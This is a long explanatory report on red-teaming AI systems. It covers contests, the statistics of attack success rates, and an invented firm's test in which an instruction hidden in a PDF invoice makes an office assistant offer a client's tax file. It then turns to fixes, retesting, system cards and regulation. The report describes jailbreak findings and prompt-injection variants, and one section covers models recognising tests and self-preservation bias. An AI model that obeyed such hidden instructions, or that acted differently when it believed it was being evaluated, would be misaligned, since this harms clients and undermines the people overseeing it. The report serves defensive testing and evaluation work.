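Fredrikson said that the public platform offers only models with guardrails, while vetted testers who sign confidentiality agreements sometimes privately attack models without them. "Guardrails" can refer to separate filters around a model or to the model's own safety training. In the earlier hijacking contest, the organisers asked companies to switch off the filters but left the safety training in place. Interpreting the new results therefore requires knowing which safeguards were switched on.

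### The missing CAMLIS report

A public exercise can also produce findings that the public never sees. In autumn 2024, Humane Intelligence ran an online contest as part of ARIA, a NIST programme that measures the effects of AI applications. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, the organisers' account, reports that 457 people enrolled in the contest, which was open to any adult living in the United States. Participants tried to make a meal planner give dangerous advice, a travel planner get its facts wrong, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers.

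The organisers then invited the 30 highest scorers to CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security held in Arlington, Virginia, that October. Four owners of AI products had applied to have their products tested. The testers formed two teams and looked for failures in six categories taken from NIST's list of generative AI risks. They also had to say whether the list was useful for red teaming. One participant recalls in *Red Teaming 2* working with others to exploit systems including a chatbot and a video avatar generator.

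The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which draws on WIRED's reporting, gives some of the results. The testers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Meta's Llama model gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers wrote in certain languages, including Telugu and Gujarati. Other systems revealed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks. Some of NIST's categories proved too vague to use.

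The finished report never came out. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had already been very difficult under President Biden. One participant suspected resistance to diversity as a topic, and others thought the government had shifted its attention to weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment. In July 2025, the new administration's AI plan called for similar testing.

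The sources are mostly anonymous and disagree about the motive, so the political explanation is credible but unproven. NIST did publish some of the programme's work. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes the pilot behind the online round, in which five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST published that report in November 2025 and a manual for planning similar evaluations in September 2026. But the pilot dealt with topics such as spoilers and meal plans, which are much less sensitive than terrorism.

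The organisers' account, published in October 2025, refers to the government partner at CAMLIS as "undisclosed" and gives no count of the failures. Without the report, outsiders can't tell what counted as a separate method or how many attempts the testers made, so the figure of 139 means very little. Company representatives attended the exercise and could take the findings back to their firms. Other firms that had built products on Llama, which anyone can download, did not have that opportunity.

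### What competitions distort

Prizes affect what people look for. The 2025 agent contest paid for the total number of successful attacks, for speed and for being first to break a model. People paid for each success have good reason to find one template and use it everywhere. In the hijacking contest, four people each supplied a family of near-identical attacks. These helped show how far a template could spread, but they made the number of successes a poor measure of the number of different flaws.

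OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 contest late, when participants already knew which attacks worked. Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on the model.

Participants also select themselves. In the hijacking contest, a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results, and everyone could move freely between models and scenarios. Nobody knows how well such volunteers represent real attackers. A criminal gang might spend months on a target that a contestant would abandon after an hour, while an ordinary fraudster may have far less skill than the best contestants.

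The targets are artificial as well. In the hijacking contest, participants could read the conversation that led up to the attack and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers rarely have that information. But participants couldn't adapt over several messages, as a real attacker might. Attacks on coding agents succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 4.8% for agents that used other tools. The organisers had based the coding scenarios on real transcripts and suspect that greater realism explains the difference. If they are right, the less realistic scenarios made the agents look more vulnerable than they are.

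Dziemian and colleagues concede much of this. They warn against treating the rates as measures of security in real products, and they plan to use more real transcripts and even out the attention each model gets. They defend the ranking more firmly. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and models with more attackers did not have clearly higher attack success rates. The platform hid the models' names and shuffled them for each participant, which made it hard to target a particular company. The ranking also stayed largely the same throughout the contest.

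The number of attackers doesn't show whether the models faced equally strong attacks, because one expert may do more damage than fifty beginners. Still, a seventeenfold gap between the best and worst models is hard to attribute to luck in who attacked which. The gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3% could be luck, so it isn't a good reason for a buyer to choose one over the other.

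Anthropic proposed the hijacking contest and commented on its design, and some of its employees co-wrote the paper with staff from OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic's models did best, and nobody from Google, whose model did worst, was an author. Because the names were hidden and the checks were automatic, it is difficult to see how anyone could have biased the attacks. The choice of scenarios is harder for outsiders to check, although the organisers have published the test environment so that others can try their own attacks.

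CAISI favours competitions because a fixed set of attacks gets easier to pass as developers learn what is in it, and defences that pass fixed tests often fail against attackers who adapt. A competition brings in people who will adapt, and few organisations could hire such people for the same money. The accountancy firm can use the results to avoid the weakest models, but it will still have to attack its own assistant, because the contestants have not seen its approval window.

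## What success rates and clean results show

The accountancy firm's testers will finish with a few attacks that they found by hand and the results of a few thousand automated attempts, most of which failed. Managers will want a single number, and the usual choice is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge decides achieved their aim. Both this rate and a report that every attack failed mean very little without a stated attempt budget and judging rule.

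### Why published rates are seldom comparable

A success rate depends on which attacks the testers tried. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examines 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large study of jailbreaks. One is a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activity, only one was a request for something that would clearly break OpenAI's policy. A model that answers acceptable requests, such as the one about dating apps, gets a bad score even though it has done nothing wrong.

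Other test sets are hard by design. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight openly available models for the engineering consortium MLCommons. They kept only prompts that had drawn an unsafe reply from at least two of 12 trial systems, and they used the setup for each attack that had worked best in their trials. This is a reasonable way to build a demanding test, but its rates are not comparable with those from randomly chosen prompts.

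The number of tries matters at least as much. Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak succeeded on 89% of prompts, compared with 31% for a rival method. *Comparison requires valid measurement* reports that their method took the best of 392 replies to each prompt, while the rival got one reply. A prompt with a 1% chance of working on each try has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. The paper also reports a test of plain harmful requests, without a jailbreak, on the model Llama 2 7B. With 50 tries each and the randomness of the replies turned up, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Huang and colleagues' best jailbreak had scored 88% with about as many tries, although under a different judge.

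Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some published rates, partly because "success" can mean that the model didn't refuse, that it made a real attempt to answer, or that its answer would help someone do harm. Changing the judge can greatly change the success rate even when the model's replies stay the same. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a test of jailbreaks spread over several messages, two automated judges gave success rates that differed by about 30% on each of two models.

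Even successive releases of one benchmark may not be comparable. Attacks raised the share of unsafe replies by 19.8 percentage points in MLCommons's previous release and by 7.57 points in the new one. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the smaller increase as progress, because the models, prompts, attacks and judge all changed.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Automated judges tend to be least accurate on the kind of text that attacks produce. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people read 6,642 replies that one automated judge had flagged as harmful and found only 1,437 harmful. On a balanced selection of these replies, four other judges did little better than chance. Sometimes nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict, so using a panel of judges does not solve the problem. More tries also create more chances for a false alarm. In one comparison, an attack with up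 to 10,000 tries per prompt looked like the best, but it came last after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

These judges would be more accurate on ordinary replies, since the study included only replies that a judge had already flagged. The target models were also fairly small and are no longer new. But a success rate is the share of replies that a judge flags, so accuracy on flagged replies matters most.

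Using the same judge for two systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each system and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. The rates differ because the judge makes different errors on each system. On the first, it catches 76% of the real successes and counts 16% of the failures as successes. On the second, it catches 90% of the real successes and counts 30% of the failures as successes.

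A team that knows its judge's error rates can correct for them. Suppose a program sends the accountancy firm's assistant 400 versions of the outsider's email, five times each. An automated judge reads the 2,000 results and flags 60, or 3%, as cases where the assistant offered to send a client's file under a misleading description. On results that people had already labelled, the judge flagged 90% of the attacks that worked (a sensitivity of 0.90). It passed 98% of those that failed (a specificity of 0.98) and wrongly flagged the other 2%.

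Let *p* be the true success rate, *r* the share that the judge flags, *s* its sensitivity and *c* its specificity. Some flags come from real successes and the rest from false alarms:

r = s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms in *p* gives r = (s + c − 1) × p + (1 − c), and solving for *p* gives:

p = (r + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

For the office assistant, the corrected success rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.88, or about 1.1%. Roughly 40 of the 60 flags are false alarms, because the 2% error rate applies to nearly 2,000 failed attacks.

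*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes this formula from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen and adds a confidence interval that allows for chance in both the test and the human-labelled sample. If the firm had checked its judge on 100 attacks that worked and 500 that failed, the 95% interval would run from zero to about 2.7%, so the 60 flags wouldn't statistically prove that any attack had worked. The firm should have someone read all 60, which might take an afternoon, but that would still miss the two or so successful attacks that the judge hadn't flagged.

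*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, the formula divides by a number close to zero.

The formula can also give an impossible answer when the labelled sample doesn't resemble the test. On human-labelled replies, the MLCommons judge missed 16.4% of violations and flagged 37.9% of safe replies. In the benchmark, it flagged 18.65% of the replies to attacks. With these figures, the formula gives a success rate of about −42%. A judge that wrongly flags 37.9% of safe replies should flag at least that share of any large set, so its error rates can't have been the same in the benchmark. The labelled replies were probably harder to judge. Maple and colleagues advise against treating their absolute rates as precise, and rely more on the ranking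 of the models.

### From one try to a hundred

An attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, it fails with a chance of 1 − p, and *k* independent attempts all fail with a chance of (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With a success rate of 1.1% and 100 attempts, this comes to about 68%. The uncorrected rate of 3% would have given 95%.

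The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the next. Suppose instead that four or five of the firm's 400 versions always work and the others never do. The average success rate is still about 1.1%. An attacker who picks one version at random and sends it 100 times has about a 1% chance of success, because repeating the same version doesn't improve the odds. Sending 100 different versions gives a chance of roughly 70%, and an attacker who knows which version works needs only one email. Defences can also make attempts dependent. If the mail provider blocks a sender after ten suspicious messages, the attacker can't send all 100 without changing addresses.

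*Comparison requires valid measurement* shows the same effect in an experiment with 100 harmful prompts. As the researchers increased the randomness of the replies, the success rate for single tries stayed at about 20% for most settings, but more prompts succeeded at least once in 49 tries. Many prompts had become less likely to work, but others that had almost never worked now had a small chance, which was often enough for them to succeed at least once in 49 tries. This change can't be seen in the average single-try rate, so a report should give the rate for each attack separately, for one try and for many.

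### What zero successes rule out

Suppose that all 2,000 attempts on the assistant fail. The true success rate could still be above zero, and the team can work out how high it could plausibly be. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a run of *n* failures would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is approximately 3/n. For 2,000 attempts, the limit is 0.15%, and at that rate a million similar attempts would produce 1,500 successes. To lower the limit to one in a million, the team would need three million attempts without a success.

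That limit assumes the best case. If the judge catches only 90% of successes, the limit rises to 0.17%. If each version of the email either always works or never does, sending it five times adds no information, so the firm has effectively made only 400 attempts and the limit rises to 0.75%.

The limit also applies only to attempts made in the same way as those in the test. An attacker who adapts will read the assistant's replies, drop what fails and try something that the testers' program never produced, such as a calendar invitation. The failure of two thousand emails is almost no evidence that a calendar invitation would fail too. A clean result may also be due to a short test or limited access to the system, and no formula can correct for that.

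### Time, cost and damage

Expert time to first success is the time a skilled tester needs to break the system. It is often more useful than a success rate, because one working attack may be all an attacker needs. Leaving testers who never succeed out of the figures makes the system look weaker than it is. If the firm's two security testers spend 12 days between them playing the outsider and never get a file, the report should state exactly that. By the same arithmetic, if successes come at a steady rate, 12 days without one still allow a rate of up to 3/12 per day, or one success every four days.

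Cost per success is the total spending on testers, computing and preparation, divided by the number of successes. Cost per distinct flaw is a better measure. If $20,000 of testing produces 40 successes that each exploit one of two flaws, the cost is $500 per success but $10,000 per flaw. The firm can compare the cost per flaw with what a fraudster might make from a client's tax file. But an attacker pays to find the flaw only once and can reuse the attack on other firms for almost nothing.

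Severity weighting counts a successful attack for more when it does more damage. Maple and colleagues score each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable, and again on whether it helps someone carry it out. In most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the reply a violation. A reply that approves of a burglary therefore counts the same as one that explains how to commit it, unless the report keeps the two scores separate. The accountancy firm might give ten points for a tax file and one for an internal phone list. These weights are a matter of judgement, so the report should also include the unweighted counts.

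A discovery curve plots the number of distinct flaws found against the time spent looking. If it levels off, the team is running out of flaws it can find with its current methods, though the curve may climb again when someone new joins. The Good–Turing estimate, which biologists use to count species, gives a rough idea of how much is left by estimating the chance that the next success will expose a new flaw. That chance is about equal to the number of flaws seen exactly once, divided by the total number of successes. If testers have recorded 40 successes and ten of the flaws have turned up only once, the chance is about one in four.

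### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A product may answer millions of questions a day, while a test might include a thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a small test by measuring how likely each question is to draw a dangerous reply, whereas an ordinary test records only whether it did.

The researchers found that the highest chance of a dangerous reply to any one question rises in a regular way as the number of questions grows. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a one in 10^6 chance of drawing a dangerous reply, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10^4 chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The researchers assume that it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in questions. The riskiest of 10,000 questions would then have a chance of about one in 460, and the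 riskiest of 100,000 about one in 60. In practice, they fit a line to the ten riskiest questions in the test and extend it.

The researchers tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 questions about each substance. From samples of 100 to 1,000 questions, the researchers forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When the researchers used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, this rose to 86%. About a third of the forecasts underestimated the risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

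An error of a factor of ten could change a developer's decision, because a forecast of one in 1,000 could mean a true rate of one in 100. Most of the tests also measured the chance that the model would produce one fixed sentence, because this takes little computation to work out from the model's word probabilities. A smaller test counted any reply that named a key ingredient, and in that test the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the riskiest question would succeed more than half the time.

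The forecasts assume that later questions come from the same source as the test questions and that attackers don't adapt. This makes the method better suited to predicting failures that ordinary customers run into by accident than failures that a determined attacker causes. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the same branch of statistics, extreme value theory, and also draws the known and future questions from one distribution.

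Jones and colleagues also used their forecasts to choose between a cheap attacking model that could generate many queries and an expensive one that generated better queries. They chose the right model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was more often the right one. When the choice made more than a hundredfold difference, they were right 79% of the time.

### Models that recognise a test

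All these calculations assume that a model behaves in a test as it does in real use, but many models can tell the difference. In *EvalDetectBench*, a project with UK AISI, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that the model rated every test as more test-like than every real conversation. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. But the researchers asked the models directly, so the scores don't measure how often a model considers the possibility of a test unprompted, or whether it then acts differently.

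Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they know they are being tested. In *Value Leakage* (2026), researchers began every prompt with a note that it was part of a test, and the bias they were measuring fell sharply in almost every model. Being told about a test is different from noticing one, though. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that remarked on a test unprompted also refused more often and got inflated safety scores, but *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that such remarks have little effect on what reasoning models do.

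Experiments that change a model's internal signals are more informative, because they can separate cause from coincidence. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to suppress the signal for "this is a test" in two models. If recognising the test had been masking a self-preservation bias, the measured rate of that bias should have gone up, but it didn't. Strengthening the signal in one of the models cut the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. Recognising a test can evidently improve a model's behaviour, but it doesn't seem to have improved these two models' original scores.

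Recognising a test can also make a model appear less safe. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that a model is more likely to comply with a request when it takes the test to be about ability, such as following a word limit, than about safety. Li and colleagues note that a model might misbehave because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

There is no standard way to adjust a clean result for the chance that the model recognised the test. This doubt is greatest for tests of what a model chooses to do, such as whether it deceives people or resists being switched off. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give such an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. The doubt is smaller when a prompt injection gets an assistant to offer a file, because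 the assistant did so whether or not it recognised the test.

The accountancy firm can reduce the problem by making its invented clients look real, with untidy folders and ordinary names. It can also compare runs in which the assistant mentions a test in its visible reasoning with runs in which it doesn't. If the assistant never mentions a test, that proves little. Li and colleagues cite work in which models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned being tested less than 1% of the time, though their behaviour didn't clearly suggest they were unaware of it.

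## Turning findings into fixes and a report others can check

By her third day, the security tester who plays the outsider at the accountancy firm has an attack that works. She emails an employee an invoice as a PDF with an instruction hidden in it. When the employee asks for a summary, the assistant offers to send a client's tax file to the tester's address. The approval window shows the file's name but leaves out the address, so the employee clicks "yes". The firm now has to turn this into a fix. (Its results below are invented, like the firm.)

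### Reproducing the attack and rating it

Someone other than the tester should repeat the attack from her written notes, using a fresh account. The firm's IT technician sends the invoice 20 times, and the assistant offers the file 12 times. When he sends it another 20 times without the hidden instruction, the assistant never offers the file. He also records the versions of the model, the filters and the assistant's own instructions. If the attack later stops working, the firm will need that record to tell whether its own fix stopped it or the model's developer happened to change something. An attack that he can't repeat should stay on the list as unconfirmed, because it may work less often than once in 20 tries.

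The next step is to rate the attack's severity, but developers have no agreed scale for this. In 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of one for jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the scale, and that it is based on the scoring system security teams already use for software flaws.

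Reviewers first score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. If it adds nothing, reviewers rate it zero and stop. Otherwise they also score how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level, for example when no quick fix exists, but they may not lower it.

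A rating on this scale can go out of date, becoming too high or too low. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became known in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time would have been severe, but it would now rate zero because every scanner detects the flaw. A technique that a trusted researcher keeps secret scores zero for ease of discovery, but it would get the top score for this as soon as someone posted it online.

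OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the company's flagship model, describes a different way to assess jailbreaks. OpenAI first checks whether a jailbreak produces help that its policies forbid, then how much worse the model performs while jailbroken. The second check matters because a jailbreak is less dangerous if it gets only poor answers from a capable model.

Anthropic's four questions help rate the theft of a tax file, although neither method was designed for such a case. The attacker gains something she could not otherwise get, the attack might work on any client's file, it takes one email, and hidden instructions are a well-known technique. The firm rates the attack as high. Under its scope, if an attack of this kind is repeatable, the firm launches the assistant with file sending switched off.

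### Finding the fault behind the attack

The invoice attack depends on two faults. The model treats text in an attachment as an instruction, and the window hides something the employee needs to know. Before anyone designs a fix, the testers vary the attack to find out how far these faults extend. They hide the instruction in a spreadsheet comment, a calendar invitation and a picture of text, and they ask for other files.

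They end up with 60 variants that work at least sometimes. They give 30 to the staff who will build the fix and hold back the other 30. OpenAI took a similar precaution with Astra. Half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreak tests came from an attacking model that had supplied none of Astra's training data.

The testers then describe the whole class of failures in one sentence: an outsider's text can make the assistant send a client's file to an address that the employee can't see. The wording matters because the staff will build a fix for whatever the sentence describes.

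### Choosing a fix

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) covers measures in the model and in the system around it and documents their known limits. A developer can also delay or cancel a release.

| Fix | Strength | Weakness | For the invoice attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | Can stop attacks that nobody has listed, in every product that uses the model | Takes time, gives no guarantee and may cause needless refusals | Only the model's developer can do it. The firm reports the attack and doesn't wait. |
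| Add a filter | Quick to install and adjust | Attackers can change the wording or the format | Strip hidden text from PDFs |
| Change the product | Limits the damage even when an attack fools the model | Makes some legitimate work slower | Show the address, and limit who can receive a client's file |
| Delay or cancel | Nobody can attack a feature that is switched off | The firm or its customers go without | Launch with file sending switched off |

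Large developers usually combine several of these fixes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections. It trained the model to resist jailbreaks, set stricter limits for high-risk accounts, and at first limited access for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did not refuse the other 8.5%, which is a good reason to keep filters and monitoring around the model.

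### Retesting with new attacks

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) observe that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. But a fix for one jailbreak may have no effect on closely related ones.

The firm starts with the cheapest option, a filter that strips hidden text from PDFs. The technician sends the original invoice 20 times, and the attack fails every time. He then tries the variants that the testers held back. The instruction in a spreadsheet comment works nine times out of 20, and the picture of text works seven times. The filter blocks only one way of hiding an instruction, and both of the original faults are still there. A team in a hurry would have closed the case after retesting the original invoice.

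The firm changes the window to show the recipient's address. It also adds an ordinary program that allows a client's file to go only to an address on that client's record, a rule that the text of an email can't change. All 30 variants now fail. A tester who knows about the changes then writes a new hidden instruction, which asks the assistant to copy the figures from the tax return into the text of a reply. No file is sent, so the program doesn't check the reply, and she gets the figures.

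The firm had described the class too narrowly, since clients care about their data whether or not it is sent as a file. The firm changes the program again, so that the program logs every client folder the assistant opens while preparing a message. The program then blocks the message, with or without an attachment, unless the recipient is listed in the records of all those clients. The testers make 200 new attempts and all of them fail, but the success rate for attacks of the same kind could still be as high as 1.5%.

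OpenAI tested Astra's safeguards in the same three ways, with old jailbreaks, systematic variations on them and automated searches for new ones. It found no material loss of protection against the old jailbreaks. The variations produced no working exploit on the benchmark that OpenAI used, which is encouraging but narrow, because a variation could draw out useful help without producing a complete exploit. The searches found new jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits. OpenAI added further protections and says it is still testing them.

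### Checking that legitimate use still works

A fix that blocks everything would pass every attack test, so the firm also has its bookkeepers repeat their 200 routine tasks to check that the fix doesn't block legitimate work. Fifty of the tasks involve sending client information outside the firm. The new program blocks six of those 50, mostly because a client has written from a personal address or a mortgage broker needs the papers. The firm decides against letting employees override the block, because tired people approve too much. Staff send the blocked messages by hand instead.

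Developers face the same choice on a larger scale. Anthropic sets its cybersecurity filters to block some harmless requests so that it can be more confident of catching the harmful ones. It made this "safety margin" larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Astra's biology results show that such caution can also block harmless requests. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested the model with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. In OpenAI's own biology test, wrongful refusals rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. The card's opening summary reports fewer unnecessary refusals overall, and the increase in biology appears only in the biology results.

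### The charge against published reports

Feffer, Sinha and three colleagues studied six exercises for *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, the 2024 paper that warned of "security theater", and found that outsiders could seldom follow these steps. The exercises were Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, two by Anthropic on versions of Claude, and the 2023 event at DEF CON.

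Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and only one to a full set of attacks. Organisers usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers but not what they spent on experts, and none gave a complete cost. All six exercises found problems, yet none led to a decision not to release the model. Organisers often left out details of their fixes, so readers could rarely tell whether a fix had worked.

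Who does the testing may partly explain this. An in-house team has reasons never to recommend stopping a release, while an outside team might recommend it but can't enforce it. The paper also surveys 104 research papers on attacking generative AI. Of these, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that nearly everyone recognises, such as leaking private data.

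The sample is only six exercises, drawn from public reports and news stories, so companies may have done better work in private. Releasing a model after a test isn't a failure if the fixes worked, but outsiders couldn't check whether they did. Feffer and Sinha don't reject red teaming, since in every case it exposed harms that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

One list of questions for organisers, offered as a draft for others to improve, covers each stage of a test. Before the test, organisers should state the model's version and safeguards, the threat model, the acceptable level of risk and the criteria for success. For the test itself, they should record who takes part and why, along with the testers' incentives, instructions, access, tools and time. Afterwards, they should state what the work cost, what they found, who may read the report and why they withheld anything.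 They should also name the person responsible for each fix and explain how they will check that it works.

### Two system cards from 2026

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. The Astra card answers many of the questions on the list.

| Question | What OpenAI discloses about its jailbreak testing |
|---|---|
| What did it test? | The model together with its safeguards, and the model alone in separate tests |
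| Against which threats? | Misuse in cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It describes three cyberattack scenarios and withholds the biological ones. |
| Who tested? | Its own automated attackers and four private firms, which it doesn't name |
| With what access? | Its own attackers could use the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies. The firms could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. |
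| With what resources? | About 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip, for one part of the automated work. No tester-days or attempts for the four firms. |
| What did they find? | New jailbreaks from the automated search, with no count or severity. None from the four firms that met OpenAI's criteria. |
| What changed? | "Mitigations", which it doesn't describe |

This card includes the scope of the testing, which reports have been criticised for leaving out. The criticism still partly applies to the testers, because the card mentions the four firms but not how much work they did. It applies most to consequences, because readers learn that OpenAI found and addressed new jailbreaks but not how many there were or how serious they were. OpenAI keeps a fuller internal report and has good reason not to publish working attacks, but a count by severity would reveal little to attackers.

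OpenAI's card for Astra does include some unwelcome caveats. Apollo Research spent three days testing the model for deception and sabotage. It judged that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the testing was short and the model often mentioned being tested. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised the card to stress that finding no failures doesn't prove that a model is reliable. Anyone who cites a card should therefore give the version's date.

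The second card, from July 2026, is for Claude Opus 5 and covers tests of malicious use of agents that write code or operate a computer, influence campaigns that an agent runs by itself, and prompt injection. Anthropic also compared the Claude website with direct access to the model and found that the website's safety instructions improve the handling of harmful requests. A firm that builds on the model without those instructions won't get the same protection automatically.

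The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. With one attempt per scenario, that result would still allow a success rate of up to about 2.3%, so "solved" overstates it. On a Gray Swan test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. The Astra card also gives a Gray Swan result for 15 attempts, 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Before using these numbers to rank the two developers, a buyer should check that both used the same attacks and had the same kinds of safeguards switched on.

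Cards have become more informative on this subject. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's card for the earlier GPT-5.2 did not break down results by product type or show how success rates changed with repeated attempts. In its card for Gemini 3, Google claimed improvements over previous models but did not give the success rates.

### What the law requires

A developer can have a duty to test without a duty to publish, or the reverse. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to carry out and document adversarial testing. It doesn't require them to publish the results.

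As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains, developers that sign the Code of Practice must give the EU's AI Office a framework, meaning a company policy for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, except when a model is about as safe as one already assessed or when the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Signatories publish summaries only when this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

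California's SB-53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish their frameworks, which must also cover models used only inside the company. With each new model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outsiders took part in them. The law doesn't require any particular kind of red teaming. It allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer breaks its own framework, but it is unclear what counts as a violation.

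A vague safety framework is hard to violate. The same study scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. The scores measure written promises, so a company's practice may be better or worse, but a court in California would have to rely on the written promises. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published safety frameworks.

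International standards offer little help so far. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that the existing standards on AI risk, such as ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, mainly address systems built for narrow tasks and largely predate today's general-purpose models. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has a management system for AI, but not how hard anyone attacked a particular model. The standards bodies ISO and IEC have begun work on red teaming as part of a series on testing AI.

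### A checklist for judging a report

Brundage and colleagues argue that findings should come with explicit conditions and lapse when those conditions no longer hold, because a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. The accountancy firm states in its own report that the results lapse if anyone changes the model, the approval window or the program that checks recipients. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that a company should be able to correct factual errors in a report but not influence its conclusions, and that the board and sometimes regulators should get the full version when the public version must omit details.

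| Ask | Be wary if |
|---|---|
| What decision did the test inform, and what result would have changed it? | No result could have stopped the release |
| Which version did they test, when, and with which safeguards on? | The report says only "the latest model" |
| What did nobody test? | There is no list of exclusions |
| Who tested, for how long, and with what instructions and access? | The report says only "outside experts" |
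| How many attempts did they make, who judged them, and how often was the judge wrong? | A percentage stands alone |
| How many distinct flaws did they find, and how serious were they? | The report gives a few examples and no count |
| What changed because of each serious flaw? | The report mentions "mitigations" and stops there |
| Did the retest include attacks that the people who built the fix had not seen? | The testers repeated only the original attack |
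| How much legitimate work does the fix block? | The report covers only attacks |
| Who accepted the remaining risk? | Nobody's name or role appears |
| What did the authors leave out, why, and who has read the full version? | Only the developer has seen it |
| What would make the results out of date? | The report has no expiry conditions |

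## Passing findings between researchers, companies and government

The accountancy firm has fixed its own assistant, but the same hidden instruction may work against assistants used by other customers of the developer or its rivals. Someone has to warn those customers without revealing the attack to fraudsters.

### From a researcher to a developer

Software security has an established way of passing on findings, called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes it after an agreed time. The delay gives the developer time to repair the flaw, and the prospect of publication discourages the developer from ignoring the report. Many published flaws get a number in a public catalogue, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), where anyone who runs the software can look them up.

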